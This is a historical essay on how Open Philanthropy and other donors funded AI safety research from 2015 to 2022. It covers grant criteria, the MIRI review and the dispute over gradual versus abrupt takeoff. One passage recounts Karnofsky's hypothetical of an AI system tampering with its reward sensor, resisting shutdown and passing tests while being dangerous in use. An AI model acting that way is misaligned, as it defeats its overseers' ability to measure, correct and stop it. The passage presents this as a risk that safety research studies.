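# Philanthropic funding of machine-learning safety research and its effect on who joined the field and what they believed, 2015–2022

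## The funders, the two kinds of safety research and the dispute over takeoff

AI safety is research that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most of it is technical research on how to build AI systems that do what people intend, and how to find out when a system will not. Between 2015 and 2022, a few donors paid for much of this research outside company laboratories. The most important was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. The FTX Future Fund, which was funded by a cryptocurrency exchange, also made grants for less than a year.

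Two claims about this funding remain unsettled. The first is that donors favoured people trained in experimental machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, over theorists who worked by argument and mathematics. The second is that the resulting mix of people shifted the field's typical view toward expecting gradual AI progress.

### The field around 2015

In 2014 almost all AI safety work took place at two institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that together they spent $1.75 million that year. The Oxford institute worked mostly on broad questions about humanity's long-run future. MIRI pursued mathematical research that placed little emphasis on deep learning, the neural-network method behind most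 of the recent progress in AI.

Few machine-learning researchers worked on AI safety. In August 2015, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described a problem that got very little attention from dedicated researchers, and even less from researchers with substantial expertise in machine learning. In a May 2016 essay with the same title, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, saw fairly little overlap between the staff of the safety organisations and people with experience in mainstream AI research.

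AI Impacts estimates that spending then doubled twice, to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. The estimates are rough because they cover only organisations with an explicit interest in AI safety and use a guessed cost of $300,000 for each company researcher. A researcher who left a nonprofit for Google DeepMind therefore raised the total without adding anyone to the field. Headcounts are a better guide to the field's size. At the end of 2016 MIRI had the largest research group, with seven research fellows, and DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. The field was so small that ten or twenty newcomers with different training could change its overall make-up.

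### The funders

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly spent the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* describes Open Philanthropy as working "primarily as outsourced staff" for the foundation for most of its history. In practice, a small team at Open Philanthropy chose the grants that the couple funded.

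The team was interested in what it called transformative AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined this as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and estimated at least a 10% chance of it within twenty years.

When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote that from 2015 it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", but this account of its own record fits the first two years poorly. The growth in 2015 came mostly from MIRI and the first researchers in industry. In 2016, the new money for small technical projects came through the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark.

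Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 to distribute to researchers. Its call for proposals drew about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. Open Philanthropy helped assess them and added $1,186,000, according to Good Ventures' grant record, *Future of Life Institute*. Open Philanthropy regarded the competition as the field's first formal request for proposals. The winning projects included work on aligning AI with human values, the economic effects of automation and the control of autonomous weapons. As a result of the grants, university spending on technical safety work rose from nothing in 2015 to about $1.2 million in 2016, most of it Musk's money.

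Smaller donors mattered most to the theorists. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a major donor to MIRI and helped to found the Future of Life Institute. The investor Peter Thiel had also given to the field, though he appears to have stopped by 2016. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists several gifts to MIRI in 2017 from people who had become rich as cryptocurrency prices rose. Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the exchange FTX launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, and it ended that November when the exchange collapsed. The fund distributed part of its money through regranting, in which a funder gives outside individuals a budget to make grants on its behalf.

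### Empirical and conceptual safety work

Empirical safety researchers train, test or inspect machine-learning systems. In learning from human feedback, for example, an AI system produces a series of behaviours, a person rates them, and the ratings guide what the system learns next. OpenAI and DeepMind published joint research on this method in 2017, and Dewey (2017), Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, singled it out as promising in the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. If it fails, researchers can see the failure in the system's behaviour, change something and run the experiment again.

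Conceptual safety work proceeds by argument or mathematics about agents and goals, without experiments on current systems. The main example is agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical programme on how an idealised reasoning agent could be made reliable. One problem it studied was uncertainty about mathematics itself. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but a real computer has to calculate, for example, the trillionth digit of pi. MIRI's researchers looked for rules by which a reasoner with limited time could assign sensible probabilities to statements it had not yet proved. Such work produces definitions and theorems that apply to any machine that meets their assumptions. Experiments on the systems of 2015 could not settle whether real machines will meet those assumptions.

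"Academic" describes a researcher's employer, "machine-learning" their training or the kind of system they study, and "empirical" their method. These don't always go together; the DeepMind safety team, for example, did empirical work outside any university. Critch and Krueger worked at university AI groups in Berkeley and Montreal, but their report, *ARCHES* (2020), is conceptual. It introduces "prepotence", a property of hypothetical AI systems, and assesses how twenty-nine research directions might affect human survival.

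The researcher Paul Christiano is even harder to classify. He wrote several papers in agent foundations and then became the main advocate of prosaic alignment, which assumes that advanced AI will come from known machine-learning methods and tries to make such systems do what people intend. In one proposal, he assumed that a system that imitates a human is safe and argued that many such systems in combination could be more capable and still safe. The proposal is about machine learning, but he supported it with argument rather than experiments. He also did empirical work on human feedback at OpenAI. A grant to a university laboratory, or to someone with a machine-learning degree, is therefore weak evidence that the funder preferred experiments, unless one also knows what work it paid for.

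### Abrupt and gradual takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems transform the world before the strongest ones arrive. In an abrupt takeoff, one system pulls far ahead within days to months. *MIRI Conversations*, which introduces a September 2021 debate between Christiano and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the gradual story as a continuous rise in investment and capability. In this story, the economy has already been growing extremely fast for some years by the time AI matches people in all areas. In the abrupt story, the arrival of such AI is a phase change, like water turning to steam.

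Christiano argues that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, so if the worse version would have almost as large an effect, the large effects should begin before the good version exists. Yudkowsky replies partly by pointing to human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment of the human brain but have had far less than a proportionate share of the human impact on the planet. He infers that a small improvement in design can produce a very large gain in ability.

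The older terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff cause confusion because writers use them for very different durations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the case for concern, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. In 2018 Christiano proposed a test based on economic output instead. As AI Impacts quotes it, takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

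The word "complete" matters because the test is meaningful only if the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise the test would be true by definition, since any economy that doubles within one year has also doubled within the four years ending with that year, assuming it was not shrinking before.

If output doubles in four years at a steady annual rate g, then (1 + g)⁴ = 2, so g is about 19%. Doubling in one year means growth of 100%. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, output takes more than twenty-three years to double. A takeoff that counts as "slow" under Christiano's test still includes four years of growth at about six times that rate.

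What comes next can be quicker. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. With human output held constant at 100, the years run like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
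| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output grows by 98% over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output brings it to more than double, so the test counts this takeoff as slow. Yet a statistician would see nothing unusual in year 1, and four years later machines produce three-quarters of everything. Tripling each year is about the fastest AI output can grow for the takeoff to still count as slow. If it quadrupled each year instead, the economy would have grown by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

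The speed of a takeoff is how long it lasts, and its continuity is whether ability rises smoothly or in jumps. These are separate questions, because a technology can advance smoothly within a month or in sudden steps that are decades apart. Yudkowsky illustrated the point with the first nuclear reactor. An hour before the pile became critical, there was a pile that was almost critical but produced no useful power, so the useful result came suddenly even though the physics was continuous.

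Output is also an imperfect measure of ability. Regulation and slow adoption can keep a capable technology out of the economic statistics for years. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay close to its usual trend until very powerful AI ends that trend. Someone else might expect continuous progress in AI abilities, but so soon and so quickly that the economy never has four years in which to double, and that forecast doesn't meet Christiano's test. Any count of how many researchers "believe in gradual takeoff" therefore depends on which of these questions they had in mind.

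### From funding criteria to a typical view

Together, the two claims about funding form an argument that the criteria shaped the grants, the grants shaped who joined the field, and the people who joined held different views and so moved the average. The early steps were an open strategy. Dewey told his audience that academic machine learning already had people with the skills the field needed, and that philanthropy could supply what was missing: professors who could host students, students who wanted to work on the problems, and workshops to bring them together.

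Open Philanthropy's criteria shaped its grants only if it preferred training in machine learning and awarded money accordingly. A stated preference is not enough, since a funder can praise one kind of work and still support another generously, as the grants to MIRI will show. A small number of grants to theorists would also be weak evidence if few theorists applied.

How many people the grants brought into the field depends on what the recipients would have done without the money. A doctoral student who already planned to work on AI safety, and whose university would have paid for the degree anyway, is not an addition to the field. Companies were also hiring. In 2016 they spent about $1.6 million on technical safety work, more than universities did, and some machine-learning researchers would have joined the field that way whatever donors did.

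The newcomers could have changed the typical view of takeoff only if they disagreed with the theorists for reasons that did not depend on joining the field. Empirical work could lead people to believe in gradual takeoff, but that belief could also lead them into empirical work. People who expect gradual progress have more reason to experiment on today's systems, because the lessons are more likely to carry over to later ones.

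The last link is a selection effect, in which a group's average view changes because people join or leave, not because anyone changes their mind. A hypothetical example shows that this effect can be large even though a funder may have caused little of it. Suppose a field has 20 members, 5 of whom (25%) expect a gradual takeoff. Another 80 people join, 60 of whom expect one, which raises the share to 65%. If half of the newcomers, including 30 who expect a gradual takeoff, would have joined without the grants, the share would still have reached 58% (35 of 60). The grants would then account for about 7 points of the 40-point rise.

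Persuasion is the main alternative to the explanation that funders changed the field's views by selecting who joined. *What just happened?*, a retrospective by a former OpenAI researcher, dates the turn toward empirical work to about the time when OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active, which is consistent with the funding explanation. But it names Christiano's public writings as the main arguments that changed the community's outlook. If selection caused the change, people who were in the field in 2015 should have kept roughly the views they had, while newcomers held different ones. If persuasion caused it, those same people should have changed their views by 2022.

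## What Open Philanthropy and its first partners looked for in grants

Open Philanthropy first had to choose between kinds of AI safety research in 2015, when it helped the Future of Life Institute spend Elon Musk's gift. It published its own strategy in May 2016, and Dewey gave a progress report in 2017. All three accounts predate most of the grants, so they are better evidence of what the funder wanted than anything it wrote with hindsight.

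### The 2015 grant competition

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI in January 2015, and Musk announced his gift soon afterwards. According to its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the institute planned to award about $6 million in a first round. It offered small research teams roughly $100,000 to $500,000 each, and larger sums for new centres on AI policy. It expected about half the money to go to computer science and the rest to policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

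Applicants had to show that their research was "topical" and "impactful". Topical research aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. The institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. Applicants could meet that condition by writing directly about advanced AI, which suited theorists, or by solving a current problem that looked like a first step, which suited experimentalists. Impact meant expected benefit per dollar, which took into account scientific rigour, originality and the applicant's qualifications. The institute did not require earlier publications on the subject, and it welcomed speculative projects that the usual government funders would probably turn down.

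The Future of Life Institute reviewed applications in two stages. Applicants for project grants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a curriculum vitae. Expert reviewers read these, and the institute invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to submit full proposals, according to its *AI grant results* (2015). Outside experts then assessed the full proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them.

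The panel chose 37 projects of very different kinds. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, lists one by Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon on AI systems that explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State proposed to study how a learning system could notice that it was failing to cope with a new situation. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won a grant to study how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell each led a project on how machines could learn what people value. The Future of Humanity Institute and a centre at Cambridge shared £1 million for policy and technical research, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

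Open Philanthropy decided to add money after reading the first-round applications. Howie Lempel, its program officer for global catastrophic risks, reviewed them with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser then at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI lab who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), they concluded that with $6 million, the panel would have to reject a number of promising proposals.

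The terms of Musk's gift also made short projects hard to fund. The institute had to pay out $2 million in each of three years, but some applicants wanted money for only one or two. If the panel gave part of the first year's $2 million to a one-year project, the same share of the next two years' money would be left without a project. Open Philanthropy's contribution let the panel fund short projects anyway.

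It also had a reason beyond the individual projects. Staff regarded the competition as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. They wanted academics to feel that applying was worth their time, and worried that talented people who were turned down would lose interest in the subject.

Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Ten did, and four of those won grants. Staff believed, but were not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. His judgement as a machine-learning researcher therefore probably accounts for about a tenth of the winners. Open Philanthropy did not name the four projects, so it is unclear whether they were experimental.

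The competition as a whole is weak evidence that donors favoured experimentalists. In GiveWell's account, the panel judged proposals on quality and did not unduly favour either mainstream academics or the existing safety field. Deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, and staff suspected that small budgets were part of the reason. The organisers had told finalists that a request for $100,000 stood a much better chance than one for $250,000, and some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between the rounds. Staff never had the chance to ask them why.

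Personal connections could have biased grant decisions for or against applicants. MIRI's executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and his predecessor had become a GiveWell analyst. Another applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several staff members.

By April 2017 Open Philanthropy had mixed feelings about the competition's results. Staff thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and another nine were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and staff thought these recipients would probably have done similar work anyway. Many of the projects were also very small, running for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year,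 which was less than staff expected one graduate student to cost.

The staff had also grown more worried about relabelling, in which a researcher describes ordinary work as safety research without changing it. This is mainly a risk with established academics, who have research programmes to continue. A funder that wanted machine-learning researchers but feared relabelling had to find out what each person intended to do, as well as how they were trained.

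### The strategy of May 2016

In Open Philanthropy's strategy post, Karnofsky put the growth of the field ahead of any particular result. Much of the near-term goal was to get more people thinking about how to reduce the risks, particularly people "with strong relevant technical backgrounds". He thought a larger field could be worth having even if its first research proved useless, though he expected it to grow best if people were doing plausible work.

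He wanted top researchers in AI and machine learning to take leading roles, but saw little in the culture or institutions of their fields that encouraged this. He also thought they were the best judges of many technical questions, such as which problems were tractable and which researchers had impressive records. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have joined the 2015 competition if its own nontechnical staff had had to pick the winners.

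Karnofsky also feared doing harm. If a funder promoted a line of research without enough input and support from leading researchers, people might take all work on long-term risk less seriously. Exaggerated press coverage could lead to premature regulation, and researchers who opposed such regulation might then refuse to discuss the risks.

For technical research, he planned to fund academic centres, requests for proposals, workshops, individual researchers, and fellowships for people who would know both machine learning and the arguments about risk. Existing safety organisations could receive money too. But he saw few grants that were ready to make, and expected the programme to take more senior staff time than money at first.

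Karnofsky also counted theoretical work as useful. His list of technical problems included making machine-learning systems more transparent and robust, formal verification, a better theoretical understanding of the properties that powerful AI systems should have, and the approach Christiano had set out in a series of blog posts. The one problem he explained at length concerned a future system that learns by maximising a reward signal. A system that plays a video game can raise its reward only by playing well. A more capable system acting in the real world might raise its reward by tampering with the sensor that records it, and then avoid being shut down to prevent repairs. This behaviour might appear only once the system was sophisticated enough, so a system could pass its tests and still be dangerous in use, and experiments with the systems of 2016 could have been falsely reassuring.

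Before publishing the strategy, staff tried to find out what AI researchers thought of it. They approached people they had no strong relationship with and tried especially to reach sceptics. They requested 35 conversations and held 25. About three-quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students or junior researchers. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most people they spoke to had not spent much time on the subject but seemed broadly supportive.

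That support is hard to interpret. Ten of the planned conversations never took place, and the people who declined included a few prominent researchers whom staff thought might be highly sceptical. Approval from someone who has given a subject little thought is also weak evidence that the plan is right. The support was better evidence that machine-learning researchers would work with the funder. Staff did not hold a comparable round of conversations with outside theorists, but they had less need to, since Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and been a research associate at MIRI.

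### How the criteria would sort applicants

Suppose two people apply for support. One has just finished a doctorate in deep learning, runs experiments and has thought little about long-term risk. The other is a mathematician who has spent five years working on agent foundations at a nonprofit and has published nothing in machine learning. The table shows which applicant each criterion would probably help.

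| What the funder looked for | Who benefits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A strong technical background in AI or machine learning | Experimentalist | The mathematician's skills are technical but come from another field |
| Leading machine-learning researchers in leading roles | Experimentalist | Well-known professors are more likely to supervise or recommend someone from their own field |
| Technical judgements by AI researchers | Probably the experimentalist | Reviewers find it easiest to assess work that resembles their own |
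| Academic centres and fellowships | Mostly the experimentalist | The money reaches people through universities |
| Grants to existing safety organisations | Theorist | There were only a few, and one of them, MIRI, did mainly mathematical research |
| Usefulness in many possible futures | Neither | Theorems may apply to many kinds of machine, while experiments may improve present systems as well as later ones |
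| Work that other donors neglect | Neither | Both kinds of research were short of money |

Most of the criteria that favor experimentalists are about training, reputation or employer, and none of them requires experiments. A machine-learning professor who wanted to do purely theoretical work on AI safety would have met them just as well. We would therefore expect the strategy to bring more people from machine learning into the field, but to produce more experimental work only if those people kept the habits of their discipline.

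Karnofsky also held views that helped the theorist, which he explained in September 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Until about 2012, he had assumed that computer scientists ignored MIRI's arguments because they had good answers to them. He decided that he had been wrong after he met more people in AI, watched the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and heard reports from the Puerto Rico conference. He now believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise on risks from advanced AI. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI, and he noted that successful machine-learning researchers had not necessarily had the time or inclination to think about it.

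Karnofsky had also become less insistent on feedback, meaning the chance to try something, see how it goes and adjust. Unlike experimental research, agent foundations offers very little of this. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he still called feedback powerful and desirable, but he now saw a reasonable hope of doing good through reasoning alone. A funder who disagreed would have had a strong reason to refuse to fund theorists.

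These views are compatible with the strategy if Open Philanthropy preferred machine-learning researchers mainly because they were scarce in the field. The field already had people who had thought hard about long-term risk, but it lacked people who could build and study learning systems. On this reading, Open Philanthropy could respect the theorists and still direct most of its effort to recruiting a different kind of researcher. The review of MIRI in the same year shows what Open Philanthropy's advisers thought of the theorists' research.

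### Dewey's account in 2017

A year later the programme had narrower technical priorities, of which Dewey named two. The first was reward learning, in which an AI system learns what people want by interacting with them, for example from their feedback. The second was reliability. Researchers need to know that a system trained on a limited range of situations will not behave very differently in new ones. Both are standard subjects for machine-learning experiments, although theorists can work on them too. Dewey said the priorities came out of conversations with MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, company researchers and academics.

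Dewey also said that a major criterion for any piece of work was whether it would be useful if AI with roughly human abilities arrived within about twenty years, a test Karnofsky had not stated in this form. This probably favoured machine learning. Karnofsky had once given weight to the argument that future AI would be too different from present systems for current technical work to be relevant. In Open Philanthropy's strategy post, he wrote that this argument has much less force if transformative AI arrives within twenty years. The sooner it comes, the more likely it is to resemble systems researchers can already study. A short deadline also counts against a mathematical programme that may need decades to mature, though neither man drew that conclusion.

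When an audience member asked about slowing AI development, Dewey replied that much safety research can't be done until AI reaches a certain level of capability. This is an experimentalist's view, since a theorist studying an idealised agent doesn't need to wait for better machines.

Dewey's way of making grants also dealt with the danger of relabelling. Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to explain, so it took what he called a personal, hands-on approach to academics. It gave some professors planning grants so that staff could spend time learning how the professors' interests overlapped with its own. It also held a workshop where grantees and potential grantees gave talks on AI alignment. He was pleased that they took up the subject quickly, with ideas close to their earlier work but from a more useful angle.

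Open Philanthropy talked to its recipients at length about which problems mattered, which makes it harder to separate selection from persuasion. If recipients later held similar views on AI risk, the similarity could have come from their training, from the funder's choice among candidates or from these conversations.

### What the funder assumed about takeoff

Open Philanthropy gave the clearest early statement on takeoff in its August 2015 report on the cause, saying it was "highly uncertain" how quickly AI would pass from below human intelligence to above it. As an example of a slow transition, it noted that chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. It also thought the evolutionary argument Yudkowsky uses for abrupt takeoff was plausible.

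In 2016, Karnofsky leaned further toward expecting sudden progress in AI. In his background post of 6 May, he asked whether AI would advance through a very large number of specialised insights or through a few methods that worked almost everywhere. He considered the question open but thought the recent success of deep learning had strengthened the case for a few general methods. He wrote that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI.

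Karnofsky had discussed the matter at length with Amodei and two other young machine-learning researchers, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. The three researchers listed the core problems that AI had yet to solve, and their work led him to think that progress on a fairly small number of them could bring AI to human level in many areas. His close contact with experimentalists had not led him to expect slow, piecemeal progress. He acknowledged that the three were his friends and did not represent researchers in general.

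In the strategy post, he listed the same possibility as a danger. The risks would be greater if AI improved "relatively rapidly and unexpectedly", because society would have less time to prepare. Such rapid improvement could happen if a few conceptual breakthroughs had very general uses. He gave lower priority to job losses partly because he expected them to develop gradually, leaving time to respond.

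Some of what Open Philanthropy published fits a gradual takeoff instead. Karnofsky expected that many people would be intensely aware of the benefits and risks by the time transformative AI was close, which assumes some visible warning. His definition of transformative AI also included systems that change the world while lacking many human abilities.

Dewey was no more explicit in 2017. He contrasted a world that had prepared for transformative AI with one in which it came "somewhat by surprise", perhaps early. That contrast is mostly about when AI arrives, not how fast things change afterwards. He came closest to the dispute when answering a question about jobs. Self-driving cars had been slow to reach the roads, and he suggested that regulation and the need to reorganise markets might delay other inventions in the same way. Once those obstacles were gone, the abilities in use could jump,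 so smooth progress in the laboratory might still have sudden effects on the economy.

Neither man gave a probability for gradual or abrupt takeoff, and neither listed a view on it among the things he looked for in a grantee. The published case for recruiting machine-learning researchers was based on their skills, their standing among other scientists, and the chance that transformative AI would arrive soon enough to resemble present systems. These reasons are consistent with an abrupt takeoff, because someone can expect AI to come from known methods within twenty years and also expect it to go from human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks.

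## How conceptual research was funded

MIRI employed more conceptual safety researchers than any other organization, and Open Philanthropy became its largest funder. But when Open Philanthropy's staff first reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, they thought poorly of it and published their reasons in unusual detail. MIRI is therefore the best case for testing whether Open Philanthropy preferred experimental researchers.

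### The 2016 review

Nick Beckstead, Open Philanthropy's program officer for scientific research, led the investigation, and Dewey did much of the evaluation of the research. MIRI sent them five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered particularly noteworthy. According to Open Philanthropy, the staff had asked MIRI to favor work by newer employees, to learn what an additional hire would contribute. They also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of their advisers, might have helped write.

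Four of the results dealt with uncertainty about unproved mathematical statements, which MIRI calls logical uncertainty. The other, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with reflective reasoning, in which a computer system reasons about computations like its own. An AI system that rewrites its own program would need to do this, but Gödel's theorems rule out a fully general version. Fallenstein and Kumar had built a limited version inside a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs.

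Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Each of the four written papers was read by two of them. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up its newest result, logical induction, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research might make advanced AI safer. Finally, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

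Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, whose outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. After talking to the advisers, the staff compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

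That comparison is a little unfair to MIRI because it covers only the five results. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, later counted ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. MIRI had also offered a paper on a game theory problem that he thought outside reviewers would like better, but Open Philanthropy left it out. Even if we double the estimate to allow for this, it is two to six years of a student's work from an organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015.

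The advisers had more serious doubts about the work's relevance. They generally did not believe that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Dewey wanted research that would be useful on about that timescale, so agent foundations did poorly on one of his main criteria. Still, some advisers thought that versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable. Christiano, who had thought about the subject the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The staff called their own conclusion particularly tentative.

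As MIRI (2016) noted, all four advisers had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which proposed safety research on machine-learning systems. People who favoured experiments were therefore judging theoretical research, the main alternative. They may have favoured experiments because they had considered both and found theory less promising, and few people outside MIRI knew the subject well enough to replace them. But a panel of logicians might have reached a different conclusion.

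### Why MIRI received $500,000

The staff thought they could defend any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year. A grant of $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. They settled on $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget.

They gave MIRI this much partly because they doubted their own judgement. MIRI had worked on the problem for many years when few others did, and if its research was better than it looked, other funders were unlikely to pay for it. The staff also valued MIRI's pessimism because they wanted someone in the field to study how standard approaches could go wrong. They credited MIRI with an early and detailed account of the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving AI systems goals that match what people want. They also hoped the research would improve, because MIRI had announced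 a second programme, on machine learning, in May 2016. A smaller part of the grant repaid MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy also gave reasons for holding back that were unrelated to the five results. MIRI had little contact with academia and very little hands-on experience of machine learning, which the staff called a problem because they expected safety research to work best in close contact with the most advanced machine-learning research. They also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on the risks.

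MIRI, a group of theorists, was ready to expand, and Open Philanthropy declined to pay for most of the expansion. This is good evidence that the funder preferred people with machine-learning experience. But the preference had limits. The staff expected to offer similar sums to strong academics, and they said that MIRI's research alone would not have justified a grant that large. They added the rest because of MIRI's other merits.

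### MIRI's forecast and its reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the results. Soares guessed how likely outside reviewers were to call each paper good, bad or "meh", and later published the figures in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He warned that he had not thought hard about the exact numbers.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What reviewers thought |
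|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not an important result |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Not an important result |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

Soares expected most reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" to accept the mathematics but not see what problem it solved. He was roughly right about the papers on logical uncertainty and too pessimistic about Fallenstein and Kumar's.

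MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, unimpressed reviews were only weak evidence that it had not. Suppose a funder thinks there is an even chance that MIRI has made substantial progress, and that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it had and 95% of the time if it had not. Unimpressed reviews would then lower the funder's estimate only from 50% to 46%.

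But a group with no progress to report could make the same prediction, and a funder who always accepted it could never learn anything from outside reviewers. Dewey saw other signs that the reviewers had understood the papers. They generally described the questions and conclusions accurately, and a few thought some of the work novel and impressive.

Soares agreed with much of the criticism. His main defence was that two of the papers mattered only in combination. The method in "Inductive Coherence" keeps probabilities consistent with the logical relations between statements. For example, if two statements cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1, even before anyone knows which is false. The method in "Asymptotic Convergence" learns from patterns. After seeing enough digits of pi, it should treat a distant digit as equally likely to be a 3 or a 5. MIRI's researchers found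 that the simplest versions of these methods were incompatible, and trying to combine them led the researchers to logical induction, a result the outside reviewers never saw.

Soares also tried to explain the deeper disagreement. Neither he nor the advisers expected the builders of the first AI systems smarter than humans to have a rigorous understanding of how those systems reasoned. But he suspected that the advisers thought it much easier than he did to make such systems safe without that understanding. He was also more optimistic than they were that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. If he was right about that, the advisers' point about deep learning is weaker, because good theory might lead people to build a different kind of AI.

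### Dewey's case for limited support

In 2017 Dewey set out his own view of "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. He began with the best argument he could make for it. People may be unable to intervene once a very capable AI system is running. If its designers have no satisfying account of how it should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. They therefore need to understand what they are doing before they build it.

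Soares thought this was a decent summary, but he believed the danger lay in small, early design mistakes that become very hard to correct later. He compared them to an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

Dewey agreed that designers would need some account of what their system was doing, but doubted that MIRI's mathematics would provide one. He had found no case in which researchers used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to explain, repair or design a real AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that no computer can run exactly. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this much weaker support than MIRI's argument needed. Soares preferred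 to cite Shannon, Turing and Bayes as precedents, whose basic theories had been useful throughout computing and AI.

Dewey was also more skeptical of the research because few AI researchers strongly advocated it. He gave about a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help people build safe AI when advanced systems first became possible, assuming people did little other safety research. He then considered an alternative that drew heavily on Christiano's writing, in which AI systems learn to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. MIRI's theory would add little if that worked, so he lowered his estimate to about 10%.

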